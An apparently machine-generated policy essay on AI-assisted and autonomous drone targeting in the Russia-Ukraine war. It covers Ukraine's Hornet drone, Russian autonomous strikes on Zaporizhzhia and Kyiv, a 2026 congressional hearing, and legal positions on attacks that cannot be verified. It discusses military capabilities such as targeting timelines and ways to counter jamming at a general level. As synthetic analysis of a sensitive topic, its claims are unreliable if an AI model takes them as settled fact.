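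The Hornet, a Ukrainian drone for attacking supply trucks, gives software a larger role. It detects, classifies and ranks targets, and an operator approves one, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*. Its cameras can pick up a target at an average of 300 to 500 meters, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, and it hits at 200 kilometers an hour, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. If the operator first sees the truck at that distance and the drone is already flying at that speed, it will hit in five to nine seconds. An operator could reject an obvious bus in that time, but could hardly check anything else.

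The military benefit seems large. The deputy commander of one Ukrainian unit told NV's *Hornet vs Zebra* that the unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. But a count of successful strikes doesn't show how many of the trucks were carrying military loads, which the operator would need to know on a road that civilians also use.

The lock can fail. Militarnyi mentions reports of Hornets that missed because the automatic system did not allow for small obstacles. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armored vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. The models have improved since then, but a force still needs to know where its drones go when they lose the target.

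A force that wanted independent access could keep a second drone watching from outside the jammed area, so that someone other than the pilot confirms the target before the lock. It could also fly drones on fiber-optic cables, which radio jamming doesn't affect, although the cable limits their range. A force that relied on the software would need to test it at dusk, in smoke and among similar vehicles, and program the drone to abort when the image no longer matches and come down somewhere empty.

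Some drones have no communications link to an operator. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes a Russian attack on July 6 in the city of Zaporizhzhia. People programmed the drone to fly to a gas station, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that its software was to choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The investigators found no antennas on the drones they examined and could read the unencrypted code that listed what to attack. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have protected the people at the gas station, because the Russian operators had chosen the place.

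On December 2, drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv during an attack that killed at least nine people. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, who said that jamming now blocks drones that depend on satellite navigation or radio control, so the remaining ones hit the city "practically 'at random'". Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator, using a small computer that costs about $100. She also cites an analyst who thinks Russia uses Kyiv as a test range and learns from residents' videos where its drones hit. If so, Russia's attacks on those residents are giving it the outcome data it needs to improve its guidance.

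These accounts come from one side of the war, and nobody outside Russia knows exactly what Russian operators can see or control. Ukraine's former defense minister told Kramer that the country has also tested a fully autonomous system. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukraine officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

### The case for speed and the September hearing

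Officers want faster targeting because a launcher that escapes during a slow approval can fire again and kill soldiers or civilians. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) raises concerns about autonomous weapons but accepts that the case for them is serious. A force gains an advantage if it can observe, decide and act before its enemy does, and no human team can process information as fast as AI. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favors using AI to help select targets for the same reason. Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators the United States must "absolutely" stay ahead.

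The argument for speed is strong for missiles in flight and launchers about to move, but weak for a building that has stood in the same place for ten years, unless it is being used for something urgent. A force could also gain speed by having software assemble the evidence, and use some of the time saved for checking. The argument doesn't require the force to use all of that time for more strikes.

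On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions concern about the erosion of meaningful human control and lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI.

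The workload calculation supports that warning. An operator with 72 seconds can approve a nomination but can't authenticate it unless someone else has already done the work. In July, Steven Feldstein, the witness from Carnegie, had argued in *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026) that AI targeting depends on surveillance, data pipelines and battle management software, so a country can't acquire it by downloading a model. The same is true of checking nominations, which also needs sensors, links and staff.

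Military leaders usually answer such warnings by saying that people make the final decision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran* reports that Cooper has said this of Central Command. The assurance matters because it rules out attacks like the one in Zaporizhzhia, but the witnesses were asking whether final approval is enough. To answer them, Central Command would have to say what the people who approve strikes can see and how long they have to decide.

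### May a force attack when neither check is possible?

Sometimes a force can neither get evidence about the target nor rely on the machine's score. For example, a drone looking for trucks to attack might fly out of communications range over terrain unlike any in its tests. People have proposed several ways to handle such cases.

One position is that a force must not attack when its commander has no view of the target and no relevant test results. Kramer notes that rights groups and the Red Cross oppose AI weapons that work without human involvement. Human Rights Watch told the UN expert group in September that combining prohibitions with regulations was a valuable framework, which would allow some systems to be banned and others restricted. The law of armed conflict also supports refusing to attack in this case. The duty to verify extends only to what is feasible, but Article 51 of Additional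 Protocol I separately forbids attacks that a force does not direct at a specific military objective. A commander without a view of the target or relevant test results has little basis for claiming to have met that requirement.

Another answer is to allow the attack only where a mistake is unlikely to hurt a civilian. A force might restrict the drone to warships in the open sea, or to a strip of the front that everyone but the enemy has left, and set a short time limit. Commanders would then verify the area before launch instead of each target afterward. This is a sensible compromise, but it brings back an independent check at an earlier stage, because commanders need good evidence that no one else is in the area or will enter it.

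According to Kramer, some experts argue that a drone that can recognize its target is safer than the bomb or shell a force would otherwise use, which cannot. This argument is persuasive when someone has already verified the target and the software only improves the aim. It is much less persuasive when the drone is searching for a target, because an artillery crew normally has separate evidence about the place it is shelling. Without tests in those conditions, nobody knows whether the drone would be more accurate than the shell.

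The last position leaves the decision to commanders, who remain responsible for the result. American law comes close to this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that federal law does not clearly restrict weapons that use AI to select and kill people without real human control. The Pentagon's own standard is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January memo apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the letter, written in June, still cites those words from the department's directive. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill also introduced in June, has not become law.

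Holding commanders responsible may make them more careful about launching such a drone, but it gives them no information about what is on the road. They could still use a jammed drone against a tank that a pilot had picked out on video, but they would have much less reason to send one to hunt for trucks where farmers also drive.
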